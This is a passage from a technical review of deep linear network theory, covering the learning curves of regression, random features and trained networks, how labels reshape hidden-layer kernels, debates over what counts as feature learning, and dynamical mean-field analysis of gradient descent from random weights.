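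They therefore checked each result in another way. For regression, a direct calculation using known random-matrix formulas gave the same curve. For random features, they derived the error for given data and hidden weights, then averaged it numerically over random draws with 100 input dimensions. For the trained network, they integrated out the first layer exactly and evaluated the remaining averages numerically. The theory agreed well with both sets of numerical results. Hanin and Zlokapa's later exact solution gives the same predictor variance for any dataset with a given $\nu$, so the trained network's curve no longer depends on assuming replica symmetry.

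### The three learning curves

For these data the signal scale $\nu$ converges to $1+\sigma_\epsilon^2/(1-\alpha_0)$. When $\alpha_0<1$ and all hidden layers have the same width, the errors are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{regression:}\quad & q+(1-\alpha_0)\,S,\\
\text{random features:}\quad & q+(1-\alpha_0)\Bigl[S(1-\alpha)^L+\nu\,\frac{L\alpha}{1-\alpha}\Bigr]\qquad(\alpha<1),\\
\text{trained network:}\quad & q+(1-\alpha_0)\,V,\qquad V^{L+1}=S\bigl[(1-\alpha)V+\alpha\nu\bigr]^L .
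\end{aligned}$$

Here $q$ is the squared bias of regression, and the equation for $V$ is equivalent to the one for $u_0$, with $V=\sigma^2u_0^L$. If the layers have different widths, each contributes its own factor $1-\alpha$ and term $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, and the order of the layers doesn't matter.

The term with $S$ in the random feature formula is the predictor variance. With one hidden layer, the data fix $P$ of the $N$ readout directions, so a fraction $1-\alpha$ remains free. The term with $\nu$ is extra squared bias. Random hidden weights amplify some input directions and weaken others, so the smallest readout that fits the data no longer produces the shortest $\theta$.

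As an example, take 500 examples, 1,000 input dimensions, one hidden layer of 2,000 units and $\sigma=1$. Then $\alpha_0=0.5$, $\kappa=2$, $\alpha=0.25$ and $S=1$.

| Noise variance | Model | Squared bias | Predictor variance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | regression | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 0 | random features | 0.667 | 0.375 | 1.042 |
| 0 | trained network | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 0.25 | regression | 0.750 | 0.500 | 1.250 |
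| 0.25 | random features | 1.000 | 0.375 | 1.375 |
| 0.25 | trained network | 0.750 | 0.547 | 1.297 |

As in Li and Sompolinsky's theory, the trained network has the same squared bias as regression, and its variance differs only when $S\ne\nu$. Here, noise raises $\nu$ from 1 to 1.5.

For $\alpha<1$, the formulas imply that random features do worse than the trained network at any depth. Let $r=(1-\alpha)V/[(1-\alpha)V+\alpha\nu]$, which lies between 0 and 1. The bracket in the random feature formula then equals $V\,[r^L+L(1/r-1)]$, where the factor in square brackets is greater than 1. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues reach the same conclusion for one hidden layer, though their printed formula for the gap has a sign error.

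### Where the errors diverge

With more examples than input dimensions, regression and the trained network both have an error of $\sigma_\epsilon^2/(\alpha_0-1)$. Random features have the same error if every hidden layer is wider than the input. But if the narrowest layer has $\kappa<1$ and $\kappa<\alpha_0$, it restricts $\theta$ to too few dimensions to fit the data, and the error becomes

$$\frac{\alpha_0(1-\kappa)+\kappa\,\sigma_\epsilon^2}{\alpha_0-\kappa}.$$

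The table shows how the error changes with the number of examples when the hidden layer has half as many units as the input has dimensions ($\kappa=0.5$, $L=1$, $S=1$).

| Data density $\alpha_0$ | Random features, no noise | Trained network, no noise | Random features, noise 0.25 | Trained network, noise 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.88 | 1.50 | 2.21 | 1.66 |
| 0.45 | 5.56 | 1.10 | 8.01 | 1.41 |
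| 0.5 | diverges | 1.00 | diverges | 1.36 |
| 0.55 | 5.50 | 0.90 | 8.00 | 1.32 |
| 0.9 | 1.13 | 0.20 | 1.44 | 2.56 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.25 | diverges |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The test error of regression and of the trained network diverges only at $\alpha_0=1$, and only with noisy labels. This is the peak that Advani and colleagues found at the end of gradient descent. The test error of random features also diverges there if all hidden layers are wider than the input. If one is narrower, the divergence moves to $P=N$, where $N$ is the width of the narrowest layer, and occurs even without label noise. The readout can't fit the part of the teacher that the hidden layer has discarded, so that part acts like label noise. At $P=N$, the hidden responses form a nearly singular square matrix, and fitting this apparent noise requires very large readout weights.

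The table shows double descent by samples, where the error peaks as the training set grows. Random features also show double descent by width, and for $\alpha_0<1$ their error diverges as the narrowest layer approaches $P$ units from either side. The trained network has no such peak in width. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues point out that even a very narrow trained network can represent any linear map with one output, because its first layer can learn the required direction and a single unit in each later layer can pass the result on.

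Training every layer can also increase the error, as the rows for $\alpha_0=0.9$ and 1 show. The fully trained network fits all the noise when $\alpha_0\le1$, whereas the bottleneck stops random features from doing so. Even so, random features have a higher error in these two rows than always predicting zero.

### The best width and depth

For random features with more hidden units than examples and $\alpha_0<1$, the best width depends on $S/\nu$. If $S\le\nu$, wider is always better. If $S>\nu$, the best choice is to make all hidden layers equally wide, with

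$$\alpha_\star=1-\Bigl(\frac{\nu}{S}\Bigr)^{1/(L+1)},\qquad \kappa_\star=\frac{\alpha_0}{\alpha_\star}.$$

At this width, narrowing the layers reduces variance by as much as it increases bias. With $\alpha_0=0.5$, $S=4$, one hidden layer and no noise, the best random feature model has twice as many hidden units as examples ($\kappa_\star=1$) and an error of 2.0, compared with 2.5 at infinite width. A layer with far fewer units than examples would have an even lower error, but only because its predictions approach zero.

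The trained network's error is lowest when the hidden layer is as wide as possible if $S<\nu$, and as narrow as possible if $S>\nu$, so no intermediate width is optimal. This is Li and Sompolinsky's condition averaged over data. In the example, the error is 1.87 at $\kappa=1$ and falls towards 1.0 as the hidden layer narrows.

The best depth for random features follows the same pattern. For $S\le\nu$, each additional layer increases the error. For $S>\nu$, the best number of hidden layers is $\log(S/\nu)/\log[1/(1-\alpha)]$, rounded down. For example, the best number is three when $\alpha_0=0.5$, $\kappa=1.5$, $S=4$ and there is no noise.

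Zavatone-Veth and colleagues state that widening the narrowest layer always reduces the error in the bottleneck regime with $\alpha_0>1$, but their formula implies this only if $\sigma_\epsilon^2<\alpha_0-1$. With stronger noise, a narrower layer does better because it fits less of the noise.

### The first correction is the same

Many studies of finite networks start from infinite width and add a correction proportional to $1/N$. Expanding either deep model's formula in this way gives

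$$\text{error}=\text{error of regression}+(1-\alpha_0)\,L\alpha\,(\nu-S)+O(\alpha^2).$$

The correction is identical whether the hidden weights are trained or random. The models first differ at second order, where random features have the larger error by

$$(1-\alpha_0)\,\frac{L(L+1)}{2}\,\frac{\nu^2}{S}\,\alpha^2 .$$

In the earlier example with noise, the first-order formula gives an error of 1.313 for both models, while the exact values are 1.375 for random features and 1.297 for the trained network. With ten times as many hidden units, the error exceeds the regression error by 0.0067 for random features and 0.0060 for the trained network, a difference of 0.0007 between the two models.

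A first-order calculation showing that narrower networks have lower error does not establish feature learning, because on these data the same calculation gives the same improvement for a model that learns no features. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues conclude that evidence for feature learning requires either second-order terms or a direct measurement of the hidden layers. The first-order term correctly predicts whether a trained network benefits from more width, but it does not predict the finite width at which random features perform best.

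The agreement also depends on measuring the error of a single sampled network. For random features, the first-order term combines a squared bias that rises by $(1-\alpha_0)L\alpha\nu$ with a variance that falls by $(1-\alpha_0)L\alpha S$. In the trained network, the whole correction is variance. Averaging the predictions of many sampled networks leaves only the bias, so the two models then differ at first order. In the wide example, the gap grows from 0.0007 to about 0.019.

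### Structured data

Real inputs vary more in some directions than in others. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Learning curves for deep structured Gaussian feature models*, extend the random feature calculation to such data and to correlated hidden weights. They mainly study the minimum-norm readout, whose prediction is the zero-temperature posterior mean. The three regimes and the locations of the divergences stay the same.

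Let $d_i$ be the input variance along direction $i$ and $\bar\theta_i$ the teacher's weight there. Define a threshold $\lambda$ by $\frac1{N_0}\sum_i\frac{d_i}{d_i+\lambda}=\alpha_0$. If the hidden weights are uncorrelated and $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha$ are below 1, random features increase the error of regression by

$$\frac{L\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,\bigl(c+\sigma_\epsilon^2\bigr),\qquad c=\lambda\sum_i\frac{d_i\bar\theta_i^2}{d_i+\lambda}.$$

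For equal variances, $c=1-\alpha_0$, as before. Suppose instead that a tenth of the directions have variance 5.5, the rest have variance 0.5, and $\alpha_0=0.5$. Then $c$ is about 10% of the variance of the teacher's output if the teacher depends only on the high-variance directions, and about 54% if it depends only on the low-variance ones, compared with 50% for equal variances. Random hidden layers therefore do less damage when the task depends on directions in which the inputs vary a lot.

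Correlated weights in the first layer can help, because correlations on its input side have the same effect as changing the input variances and the teacher. Correlations in later layers never reduce the error of the minimum-norm readout, and they leave the approximate scaling laws unchanged. If the $j$th input variance falls as $j^{-(1+\omega)}$ and there is no noise, the error falls roughly as $P^{-\omega}$ when there are fewer examples ($P$) than hidden units ($N$), and as $N^{-\omega}$ when there are fewer hidden units than examples.

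Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan report that the error of a trained network is still that of regression plus a variance term, and that it still matches that of a random feature model to first order.

Schröder, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Deterministic equivalent and error universality of deep random features learning*, prove a formula for the error of deep random features models with general input correlations and a ridge (L2) penalty on the readout. Their proof covers targets that depend on the same hidden layers as the model, but not targets generated by a teacher that acts on the raw inputs.

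When data is structured, regression on learned features can also outperform plain regression. In *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026) take one gradient step in an infinitely wide deep linear network with mean-field scaling, then fit a ridge regression on its hidden responses. The step multiplies the predictions of ordinary ridge regression by a factor of at least 1. This restores some of the signal that the ridge penalty suppressed but also amplifies noise.

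If the inputs vary equally in all directions, Bhandarkar and Hanin prove that no choice of step size and penalty beats ordinary ridge regression with the best penalty. The same is true if the inputs have extra variance $\gamma$ in one direction that the teacher doesn't depend on. If the teacher does depend on that direction, with weight $\rho$, learned features can beat every ordinary ridge regression. For $\alpha_0=0.2$ and $\gamma=10$, their theorem guarantees this when $\rho^2/\sigma_\epsilon^2$ is between about 0.13 and 0.48.

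## Do the hidden layers learn about the task?

Under the standard scaling, the average kernel of a trained hidden layer has almost the same entries as in an infinitely wide network, where the labels have no effect on it. But the variance of the predictions differs from its infinite-width value by a factor of $(u_0/\sigma^2)^L$, which can be far from 1. The labels therefore seem to change the predictions but not the hidden layers.

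### One direction among many

A network with one hidden layer and one output shows what happens. The output depends on the hidden responses only through their component along the readout vector $a$. The other $N-1$ perpendicular components don't affect the fit, so they keep their prior distribution, and each contributes $K_0$ on average to $X_1^\top X_1$. Along $a$, interpolation forces the response to example $\mu$ to equal $\sqrt N\,y^\mu/\|a\|$. The average squared readout weight, $\|a\|^2/N$, is the random scale $s$ of the exact solution, which settles at $u_0$ in the proportional limit. Adding up the components gives

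$$\langle K_1\rangle=\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\Bigl[(N-1)K_0+\frac{1}{u_0}\,yy^\top\Bigr].$$

Li and Sompolinsky reached the same formula by integrating out the weights. The kernel sums over all $N$ hidden directions but the prediction uses only one, so the labels account for only about $1/N$ of each kernel entry.

Li and Sompolinsky explain the small change by comparing the number of constraints with the number of weights. The training set imposes $P$ constraints, which is of order $N$, but each hidden matrix has about $N^2$ weights. The prior therefore outweighs the data in the hidden layers, and the covariances of individual hidden weights change only at order $1/N$. The readout has only $N$ weights, so the same constraints can change it substantially. For example, with 500 training examples, 1,000 input dimensions, 1,000 hidden units, $\sigma=1$ and $r_0=0.25$, $u_0$ is 0.683 and training lowers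 the average squared length of the readout from 1,000 to 683. The average squared length of the hidden matrix also falls by 317, from 1,000,000 to 999,683.

But small changes to the kernel's entries can add up. Suppose that the 500 inputs are perpendicular, the labels are $\pm1$ and $K_0$ is the identity matrix. Then $r_0=u_0=1$, and the label term changes each entry of the average kernel by only 0.001. The contributions of these changes to $\frac1P y^\top K_1y$ all have the same sign, so it rises from 1 to 1.5. The hidden layer therefore changes at leading order, but only in one direction out of 500.

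This change makes the labels easier to read out. With an untrained hidden layer, $\frac1P y^\top K_1^{-1}y$ would be $1/(1-\alpha)=2$, but its average over trained networks is $r_0/u_0=1$, so fitting the labels takes a readout with half the squared length. The variance of the predictions does not reflect this change, because $u_0$ equals its infinite-width value here.

The inverse kernel can be misleading in the opposite way. For $\alpha<1$, Li and Sompolinsky find that

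$$\langle K_l^{-1}\rangle\approx\frac{K_0^{-1}}{\sigma^{2l}(1-\alpha)^l},$$

which differs from the infinite-width value at leading order. However, untrained hidden layers have the same average inverse, so the difference isn't a sign of learning. The labels enter only through small corrections, which again add up along $y$. Above $\alpha=1$, the trace of the average inverse grows as $1/T$ at low temperature, while the average readout $\langle r_l\rangle$ stays finite.

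### Deeper layers and small prior variance

For layer $l$ of a network with $L$ hidden layers, the formula becomes

$$\langle K_l\rangle=\sigma^{2l}\Bigl(1-\frac1N\Bigr)^lK_0+\frac{c_l}{N}\,yy^\top,\qquad c_l=\frac{\sigma^{2l}}{u_0^L}\sum_{j=0}^{l-1}\Bigl(\frac{u_0}{\sigma^2}\Bigr)^j .$$

The label term has the same pattern in every layer, and its strength relative to the first term grows with $l$.

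The label term becomes visible in individual entries when $\sigma$ is small. The prior then shrinks ordinary signals by a factor of $\sigma^2$ at every layer, but the direction that carries the prediction must stay strong enough to produce the labels. The ratio of the label term to the first term therefore grows as $\sigma^{-2l}/N$ in layer $l$. With 1,000 units per layer and $\sigma=0.1$, this ratio is 0.1 in the first hidden layer, 10 in the second and 1,000 in the third, apart from factors that don't depend on $\sigma$. At $\sigma=1$ it would be 0.001 in all three. This is why Li and Sompolinsky use $\sigma=0.1$ to display hidden kernels, and their pictures therefore show strongly regularised networks.

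Zavatone-Veth, Canatar and colleagues, in *Asymptotics of representation learning in finite Bayesian neural networks* (2021), derive the first correction to infinite width for a much larger class of networks. They require only squared loss, a linear readout and a well-defined infinite-width limit. They keep $P$ fixed as the width grows. For any quantity $O$ that depends on the hidden layers but not on the readout weights, they find

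$$\langle O\rangle\approx\langle O\rangle_{\text{prior}}+\frac12\sum_{\mu\nu}\Bigl[C^{-1}\bigl(YY^\top-MC\bigr)C^{-1}\Bigr]_{\mu\nu}\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{prior}}\bigl(O,K_L^{\mu\nu}\bigr).$$

Here $M$ is the number of outputs, $Y$ is the $P\times M$ matrix of labels, and $C$ is the infinite-width kernel of the top layer plus $TI$. Half the matrix in square brackets is the gradient of the labels' log probability with respect to the kernel. The posterior gives more weight to networks whose top kernel makes the labels more probable, and this also shifts any hidden quantity that varies with that kernel. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues call the result a conjecture because they do not bound the terms they leave out.

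In a deep linear network with one output at zero temperature, it gives

$$\langle K_l\rangle\approx\sigma^{2l}\Bigl[\Bigl(1-\frac lN\Bigr)K_0+\frac{l}{N\sigma^{2L}}\,yy^\top\Bigr].$$

This is Li and Sompolinsky's formula with $u_0$ replaced by its infinite-width value $\sigma^2$. At finite load, this replacement can make the label term too small. In the network with $u_0=0.683$, it would be too small by about a third. If the layers have different widths, $l/N$ becomes the sum of $1/N_j$ over the layers up to $l$. A narrow layer therefore strengthens the label term in that layer and in all later layers, however wide they are, but not in earlier ones.

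Zavatone-Veth and colleagues tested this on linear networks with two hidden layers, trained by Langevin dynamics on 5,000 MNIST images. The kernels' deviation from the infinite-width prediction fell in inverse proportion to the width and was twice as large in the second layer as in the first. The individual kernel entries also matched the theory, with slight discrepancies in the narrowest networks.

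### Several outputs

With $M$ outputs, the order parameter becomes a symmetric $M\times M$ matrix $U_0$ rather than a single number. The auxiliary vector in Li and Sompolinsky's derivation becomes a matrix with one column per output, and averaging over a layer's weights produces the determinant of an $M\times M$ matrix instead of a scalar.

At zero temperature, $U_0$ has the same eigenvectors $v_k$ as $\frac1P Y^\top K_0^{-1}Y$, whose eigenvalues are $r_k$. Each $v_k$ defines a combination of outputs with labels $Yv_k$, and the corresponding eigenvalue $u_k$ of $U_0$ solves the single-output equation with $r_k$ in place of $r_0$. The mean prediction is still the minimum-norm interpolant. The covariance of the outputs for a new input is $U_0^L$ times $K_0(x,x)-k_0^\top K_0^{-1}k_0$, so random errors in different outputs can be correlated.

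With several outputs, the error no longer has to be monotonic in the width. The following example has two outputs, one hidden layer, $\sigma=1$, and eigenvalues $r_1=0.2$ and $r_2=1.8$. The total variance is proportional to $u_1+u_2$.

| Load $\alpha$ | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 1.34 | 1.79 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 1.46 | 1.77 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 1.68 | 1.90 |
| very large | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2 |

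An intermediate width has the lowest error here, because $u_1$ falls faster at first and $u_2$ goes on rising for longer.

Several outputs also change what the hidden layers represent. The label term in the average kernel becomes

$$\frac1N\sum_k c_{kl}\,(Yv_k)(Yv_k)^\top ,$$

where $c_{kl}$ is the earlier coefficient with $u_k$ in place of $u_0$. It is largest for the smallest $u_k$, so the hidden layers don't simply copy the similarities between labels. Li and Sompolinsky demonstrate this with two binary labels, each given by the sign of the input along one direction. One direction has a tenth of the variance of the other. The labels sort the examples into four groups, but the label term in the hidden kernel shows only two, in both theory and simulation. The distinction along the weak input direction has almost disappeared.

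The second example uses 100 MNIST images of the handwritten digits 1, 5, 6 and 7. The inputs are fixed random nonlinear features of these images. Four outputs identify the digits, and two more indicate whether the digit belongs to the pair 1 and 7 or the pair 5 and 6. The network has 1,000 input dimensions and three hidden layers of 1,000 linear units, with $\sigma=0.1$. As predicted, the task-related part of the kernel grows from layer to layer. Relative to differences between the pairs, differences between single digits are more pronounced in all three hidden layers than in the labels, and they fade towards the output.

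This may be because, for small $\sigma$, $c_{kl}$ is approximately $\sigma^2/u_k^{L-l+1}$, so the extra weight on combinations with small $u_k$ is greatest in the first layer. If the inputs are perpendicular and of equal length, the strength of each combination in layer $l$ is proportional to its strength in the labels raised to the power $l/(L+1)$. With three hidden layers, a coarse distinction four times as strong as a fine one in the labels would be 1.4, 2 and 2.8 times as strong in successive hidden layers, with the ratio growing by the same factor at each layer.

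### A test of the links between outputs

With one hidden layer, the matrix order parameter's entry for outputs $b$ and $c$ is the average of $a_b\cdot a_c/N$, where $a_b$ and $a_c$ are the readout vectors of the two outputs. At infinite width, this average is zero for different outputs. Baglioni, Giambagli and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel shape renormalization explains output-output correlations in finite Bayesian one-hidden-layer networks*, trace the significance of this to Radford Neal, who noticed that an infinitely wide network with several outputs behaves like several separate networks, so its hidden units don't represent features that the outputs share.

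They measured the overlaps in networks with a single hidden layer of nonlinear units, where the same matrix appears with a nonlinear kernel in place of $K_0$. The networks had one output per class and were trained on 1,000 greyscale images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They sampled the posterior by Langevin dynamics at $T=0.01$ and $\sigma=1$ for about 50 million steps, and compared the overlaps with the theory at $\alpha=0.1$ (10,000 hidden units) and $\alpha=1$.

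Theory and simulation agreed at both loads. At $\alpha=0.1$ the overlaps between classes were very small. At $\alpha=1$, cars, ships and trucks had overlaps of about $-0.1$ with one another, whereas the prior gives 0 between different classes and 1 for a class with itself. Baglioni and colleagues argue that vehicles share visual features and so produce similar hidden responses. To tell two such classes apart, the network needs readout vectors that point partly in opposite directions.

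These links between outputs did not make the networks much better at classification. In a separate experiment, Baglioni and colleagues trained ReLU networks with Adam, a variant of gradient descent, and tuned the settings carefully. The networks did about as well as the best infinite-width theory on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class subset of the ImageNet photographs, though they did slightly worse on CIFAR-10 at $\alpha\approx15$.

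### Convolutional layers

A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position of a signal or image. Each layer has several filters, whose outputs are called channels, and the number of channels $C$ takes the place of the width. Bassetti and colleagues give exact finite-size solutions for the fully connected network with several outputs and for a linear convolutional network with one output.

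For the fully connected network, the random scale $s$ becomes a product of random $M\times M$ matrices, one for each hidden layer. Each matrix is the average of the outer products of $N$ independent Gaussian vectors with themselves, so it follows a Wishart distribution. With ten outputs ($M=10$) and 1,000 units per layer ($N=1{,}000$), a symmetric matrix with 55 distinct entries replaces each hidden matrix of a million weights.

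In the convolutional network, the random matrices have a row and a column for every input position. Their combined effect is a matrix $R$, and the kernel between two inputs is

$$K(x,x')\propto\sum_{i,j}R_{ij}\,x_i\cdot x'_j ,$$

where $x_i$ is the vector of input channels at position $i$. With infinitely many channels, $R$ is the identity. The kernel then compares each position only with the same position in the other input, exactly as in a fully connected linear network, and the filters' knowledge of which positions are neighbours has no effect. With finitely many channels, $R$ can depend on the labels. It can give some positions more weight than others and can compare different positions with each other. Physicists call this local kernel renormalization. Because it changes the kernel's shape, it can change the mean prediction even with one output at zero temperature.

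Bassetti and colleagues prove this for one-dimensional signals whose ends join up, and their proof requires more channels than positions. A signal with 784 positions, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, would need at least 785 channels. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues' first-order theory doesn't have this restriction. In their simulations with one- and two-dimensional filters, the deviation of the hidden kernels from the infinite-width limit fell in inverse proportion to the number of channels.

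### Gated linear networks

Gates can also change the kernel's shape. In *Globally Gated Deep Linear Networks*, Li and Sompolinsky (2022) multiply the signals between layers by fixed functions of the input, $g_1(x),\dots,g_J(x)$. A gate might equal 1 when a random projection of the input is positive and 0 otherwise. Every connection above the first layer has a separate trained weight for each gate, and all units share the same gates. The gates make the network nonlinear in its input, but its output is still linear in the weights of any one layer, so the same integration method works.

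With one hidden layer, the effective kernel is

$$\tilde K(x,x')=\frac1J\,g(x)^\top U\,g(x')\;K_0(x,x'),$$

where $U$ is a $J\times J$ matrix that holds the average overlaps between the readout weights of different gates. At infinite width $U$ is proportional to the identity, so all gates count equally. At finite load, training can strengthen the useful ones. The mean prediction then depends on the width, which it never does in an ordinary deep linear network at zero temperature.

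Whether this helps depends on the task. Li and Sompolinsky trained gated networks to imitate a ReLU network whose inputs fell into five groups, using gates that each responded to one group. Wider gated networks had lower error when the ReLU network relied equally on all five groups, but narrower ones did better when it relied mainly on one, because $U$ gave more weight to that group's gates. Gradient descent from random weights produced the same trends, though not the same exact values.

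They found a similar split when one network learned two or more tasks. Narrower networks kept the tasks further apart and made fewer errors when the tasks assigned unrelated labels to the same images. Wider networks did so when the tasks differed in how the pixels were shuffled.

Depth can also erase information about how similar two inputs are. With very many random gates and infinite width, the similarity of two inputs at an angle $\theta$ becomes $(1-\theta/\pi)^L\cos\theta$. For inputs 60 degrees apart, this is 0.33 with one hidden layer and 0.07 with five, so a deep enough network treats all distinct inputs as unrelated. In simulations at finite load, training slowed this loss. Depth also limits the theory in practice, because the width must remain much larger than the size of the order parameter, which grows as $J^L$.

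### Does rescaling a kernel count as feature learning?

Researchers disagree about what to call the effect of $u_0$. Helias and colleagues distinguish two current views of feature learning in Bayesian networks, one in which a scaling parameter changes the infinite-width kernel and another in which the kernel adapts more flexibly.

The first definition of feature learning is based on the effective kernel, the one that gives the right predictions after averaging over all the weights. If this kernel depends on the labels, the network has learned from them in a way that an infinitely wide network can't. Bassetti and colleagues use this definition when they treat the label-dependent distribution of their random matrices as a measure of feature learning. By this definition, a deep linear network with one output learns features whenever $u_0\ne\sigma^2$.

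This is a weak kind of learning, however, because multiplying a kernel by a number doesn't make any input feature more important than another. Bayesian linear regression with a suitable $\sigma$ does the same without any hidden layers.

The second definition concerns the hidden layers themselves. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues count a change in a hidden kernel as representation learning only if it depends on the labels, which excludes the changes that finite width causes in random networks. By this definition, a deep linear network with one output learns representations even when $u_0=\sigma^2$, as the example with perpendicular inputs shows. But this learning doesn't necessarily improve predictions. If one substitutes the average kernel of a single hidden layer into the zero-temperature formula for the mean prediction, the label term cancels and leaves the minimum-norm interpolant.

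For a single output, the two sides describe the same trained network and disagree mostly about what "feature learning" means. A change in the effective kernel's shape is stronger evidence of feature learning than a change in its size, because it can alter which inputs count as similar in the network's predictions. Gates and convolutional layers allow such a change. Networks with several outputs are an intermediate case, because $U_0$ links the outputs but does not change the mean prediction at zero temperature.

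### What mean-field scaling changes

The mean-field scaling divides the output by a further factor of $\sqrt N$, and in the Bayesian version it also divides the temperature by $N$. To produce labels of order one, the hidden direction along the readout now needs responses $\sqrt N$ times larger. Its contribution to the kernel is therefore $N$ times larger, which cancels the $1/N$ in front of the label term. With one hidden layer, one output and a fixed training set,

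$$\langle K_1\rangle\to\sigma^2K_0+\frac{\sigma^2}{u_0}\,yy^\top\qquad\text{as }N\to\infty .$$

The labels now change every entry by an amount that doesn't shrink with width.

The order parameter also moves away from its prior value without a finite load. Bassetti and colleagues show that the data term in the exponent becomes proportional to $N$, like the prior term, even when $P$ stays fixed. At zero temperature with one output, their result reduces to

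$$\frac{u_0}{\sigma^2}-1=\frac{P\,r_0}{u_0^L}.$$

One example has ten perpendicular inputs with labels of $\pm1$, one hidden layer, $\sigma=1$ and $K_0=I$. As the width grows under the standard scaling, $u_0$ tends to 1 and the off-diagonal entries of the hidden kernel tend to zero. Under the mean-field scaling, $u_0$ tends to 3.7, and those entries tend to $0.27$ for two inputs with the same label and $-0.27$ for two with different labels.

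Bassetti and colleagues point out that, in this limit, the outputs of an untrained random network shrink to zero as the width grows, so the prior on functions collapses to a single point. The posterior over the random matrices still has a well-defined limit that depends on the data.

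## What happens when training starts from random weights at finite width?

Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization*, calculate the training and test loss after each step when every layer starts from independent random weights and $P$, $N$ and $N_0$ grow in proportion. The solutions of gradient descent described so far don't cover this case, because they either need aligned or balanced starting weights or leave out the load. The posterior depends on the load but doesn't describe the course of training.

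Their method, dynamical mean-field theory, comes from the physics of magnets with random interactions. It replaces each layer by one typical unit, which responds to random noise and to its own past. The order parameters are now functions of time rather than single numbers like $u_0$.

### One vector instead of P responses

All weights start as independent Gaussians of variance 1. The inputs are standard Gaussians, and a linear teacher $\bar\theta$ of length 1 produces the labels, with noise of variance $\sigma_\epsilon^2$. The network computes

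$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\gamma_0\sqrt\kappa}\;\frac{a^\top W_L\cdots W_1x}{\sqrt{N_0N^L}} .$$

The richness $\gamma_0$ controls how much the hidden layers change. Keeping $\gamma_0$ constant as the width grows gives the mean-field scaling, while $\gamma_0=1/\sqrt\kappa$ cancels the prefactor and gives the standard scaling. Training minimizes half the mean squared error with learning rate $N\eta\gamma_0^2$, so that $\gamma_0$ doesn't affect the initial tangent kernel.

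A theory of a nonlinear network has to follow every unit's response to every example. In a linear network, the response to a sum of inputs is the sum of the responses, so one can combine the examples first. Let $\Delta_\mu=y^\mu-f(x^\mu)$ be the error on example $\mu$, and define

$$h_0=\frac{\sqrt{N_0}}{P}\sum_\mu\Delta_\mu x^\mu,\qquad h_1=\frac{W_1h_0}{\sqrt{N_0}},\qquad h_\ell=\frac{W_\ell h_{\ell-1}}{\sqrt N}\quad(\ell\ge2).$$

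The vector $h_\ell$ is the average of layer $\ell$'s responses, weighted by the current errors. The backward signals, $g_L=a$ and $g_{\ell-1}=W_\ell^\top g_\ell/\sqrt N$, measure how strongly each unit affects the output. They are the same for every example because the units have no nonlinearity whose slope could vary. A gradient step needs nothing else:

$$W_\ell\to W_\ell+\frac{\eta\gamma_0}{\sqrt N}\,g_\ell h_{\ell-1}^\top,\qquad a\to a+\eta\gamma_0h_L ,$$

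with $\sqrt{N_0}$ in place of $\sqrt N$ for $W_1$. After $t$ steps, each weight matrix is its random start plus a matrix of rank at most $t$.

### The first two steps by hand

Take one hidden layer, unlimited data and no label noise, and let $v=\sqrt{N_0}(\bar\theta-\theta)$ be the remaining error in the weights. The test loss is $\|v\|^2/N_0$, and $h_0=v$ because the inputs are uncorrelated. Before training, the network computes a random function, so

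$$v(0)=\sqrt{N_0}\,\bar\theta-r(0),\qquad r(0)=\frac{\sqrt{N_0}}{\gamma_0N}W_1^\top a(0),$$

where the entries of $r(0)$ have variance $1/(\kappa\gamma_0^2)$. The hidden layer then receives

$$h_1(0)=\frac{W_1v(0)}{\sqrt{N_0}}=W_1\bar\theta-\frac{1}{\gamma_0N}W_1W_1^\top a(0).$$

If $W_1$ and $v(0)$ were independent, this would be pure Gaussian noise. But $v(0)$ already contains $W_1$. Each diagonal entry of $W_1W_1^\top$ is a sum of $N_0$ squares and is close to $N_0$, so the last term contains $-a(0)/(\kappa\gamma_0)$. The off-diagonal entries contribute sums of many independent terms, which do behave like new noise. Therefore

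$$h_1(0)=u(0)-\frac{a(0)}{\kappa\gamma_0},\qquad a(1)=\Bigl(1-\frac\eta\kappa\Bigr)a(0)+\eta\gamma_0u(0).$$

The $a(0)$ term in $h_1(0)$ is a response term. It arises because a signal passes backward through $W_1^\top$ and then forward through the same weights. Here it shrinks the readout, which helps remove the random initial function. It disappears in an infinitely wide network.

The updated readout passes through $W_1^\top$ again, which produces another response term:

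$$v(1)=\sqrt{N_0}\,\bar\theta-r(1)-A\,v(0),\qquad A=\eta\Bigl(2-\frac\eta\kappa\Bigr).$$

The change in the readout contributes $\eta$ to $A$, and the change in $W_1$ contributes the rest.

At the second step, the past matters too. For $\kappa=\gamma_0=1$ and $\eta=0.1$,

$$h_1(1)=u(1)-a(1)+0.19\,a(0)+0.152\,a(0).$$

The term $0.19\,a(0)$ arises because $v(1)$ still depends on $r(0)$, and the term $0.152\,a(0)$ comes from the first change to $W_1$. The component of the readout along its starting direction is 0.9 of its original size after one step and 0.844 after two. Without these two memory terms, it would have fallen to 0.81 after two steps.

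### Correlation and response functions

In general, the calculation needs two kinds of order parameter. A correlation function compares a vector at two times, such as

$$C^h_\ell(t,s)=\frac1N h_\ell(t)\cdot h_\ell(s).$$

The functions $C^g_\ell$, $C^v$ and $C^\Delta$ do the same for the backward signals, the weight errors and the training errors. Setting the two times equal gives the training loss, $C^\Delta(t,t)$, and the test loss, $C^v(t,t)+\sigma_\epsilon^2$. A response function measures how much a small perturbation at time $s$ changes a variable at time $t$.

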